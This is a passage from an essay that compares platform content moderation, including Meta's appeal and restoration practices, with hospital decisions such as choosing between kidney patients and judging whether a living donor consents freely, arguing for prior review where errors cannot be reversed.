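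The argument doesn't apply to all moderation. Deciding whether "Death to the minister" is a slogan requires judgment but is unlikely to traumatise anyone. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's complaint that critics object to the trauma when people moderate, and to lost jobs and accountability when AI does. A platform can reduce the conflict by treating disturbing content differently from content that is hard to judge. Some posts are both, such as footage of a killing that may be evidence of a war crime. For those, shorter shifts and blurred images would protect reviewers without leaving the decision to a machine.

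### Where the comparison breaks down

Moderation can tolerate a fairly high error rate because platforms have ways to recover from mistakes. The author of a removed post usually knows about the removal and has a reason to complain. Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint. Meta can then restore the post. It can also demote a doubtful post instead of removing it.

These safeguards have gaps even on a platform. A post calling people to a demonstration is of little use if Meta restores it the day after the event. The minister may never see the caption and so never report it. Losing an account does more damage than losing a post, and Facebook restored about 862,000 accounts in the EU after complaints in the first half of 2025. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board did not agree to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts until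 late 2025.

The choice between two patients for one kidney has almost none of this protection. Patient B may never learn that there was a choice, and no appeal can reverse it after the operation. A hospital therefore could not rely on the platforms' practice of acting first and correcting later. It would need to review close cases before deciding, for example by having a second person examine them while the offer is still open.

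A hospital can seldom reuse a decision on a whole case, because patients differ, and so do families who press a daughter to donate. But some questions recur across cases, such as whether past drinking should count against a patient. A committee can settle such a question once, publish its reasons and let the software apply the answer. Patients could then challenge the rule before it affects them.

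A written rule can't fully settle, however, whether the woman who offers her brother a kidney is acting freely. It can require a private interview, but no definition of pressure will anticipate everything a frightened person might say in it. If the hospital scored interviewers on how closely their judgments matched a written definition, as platforms score moderators, it would discourage them from noticing what the definition left out.
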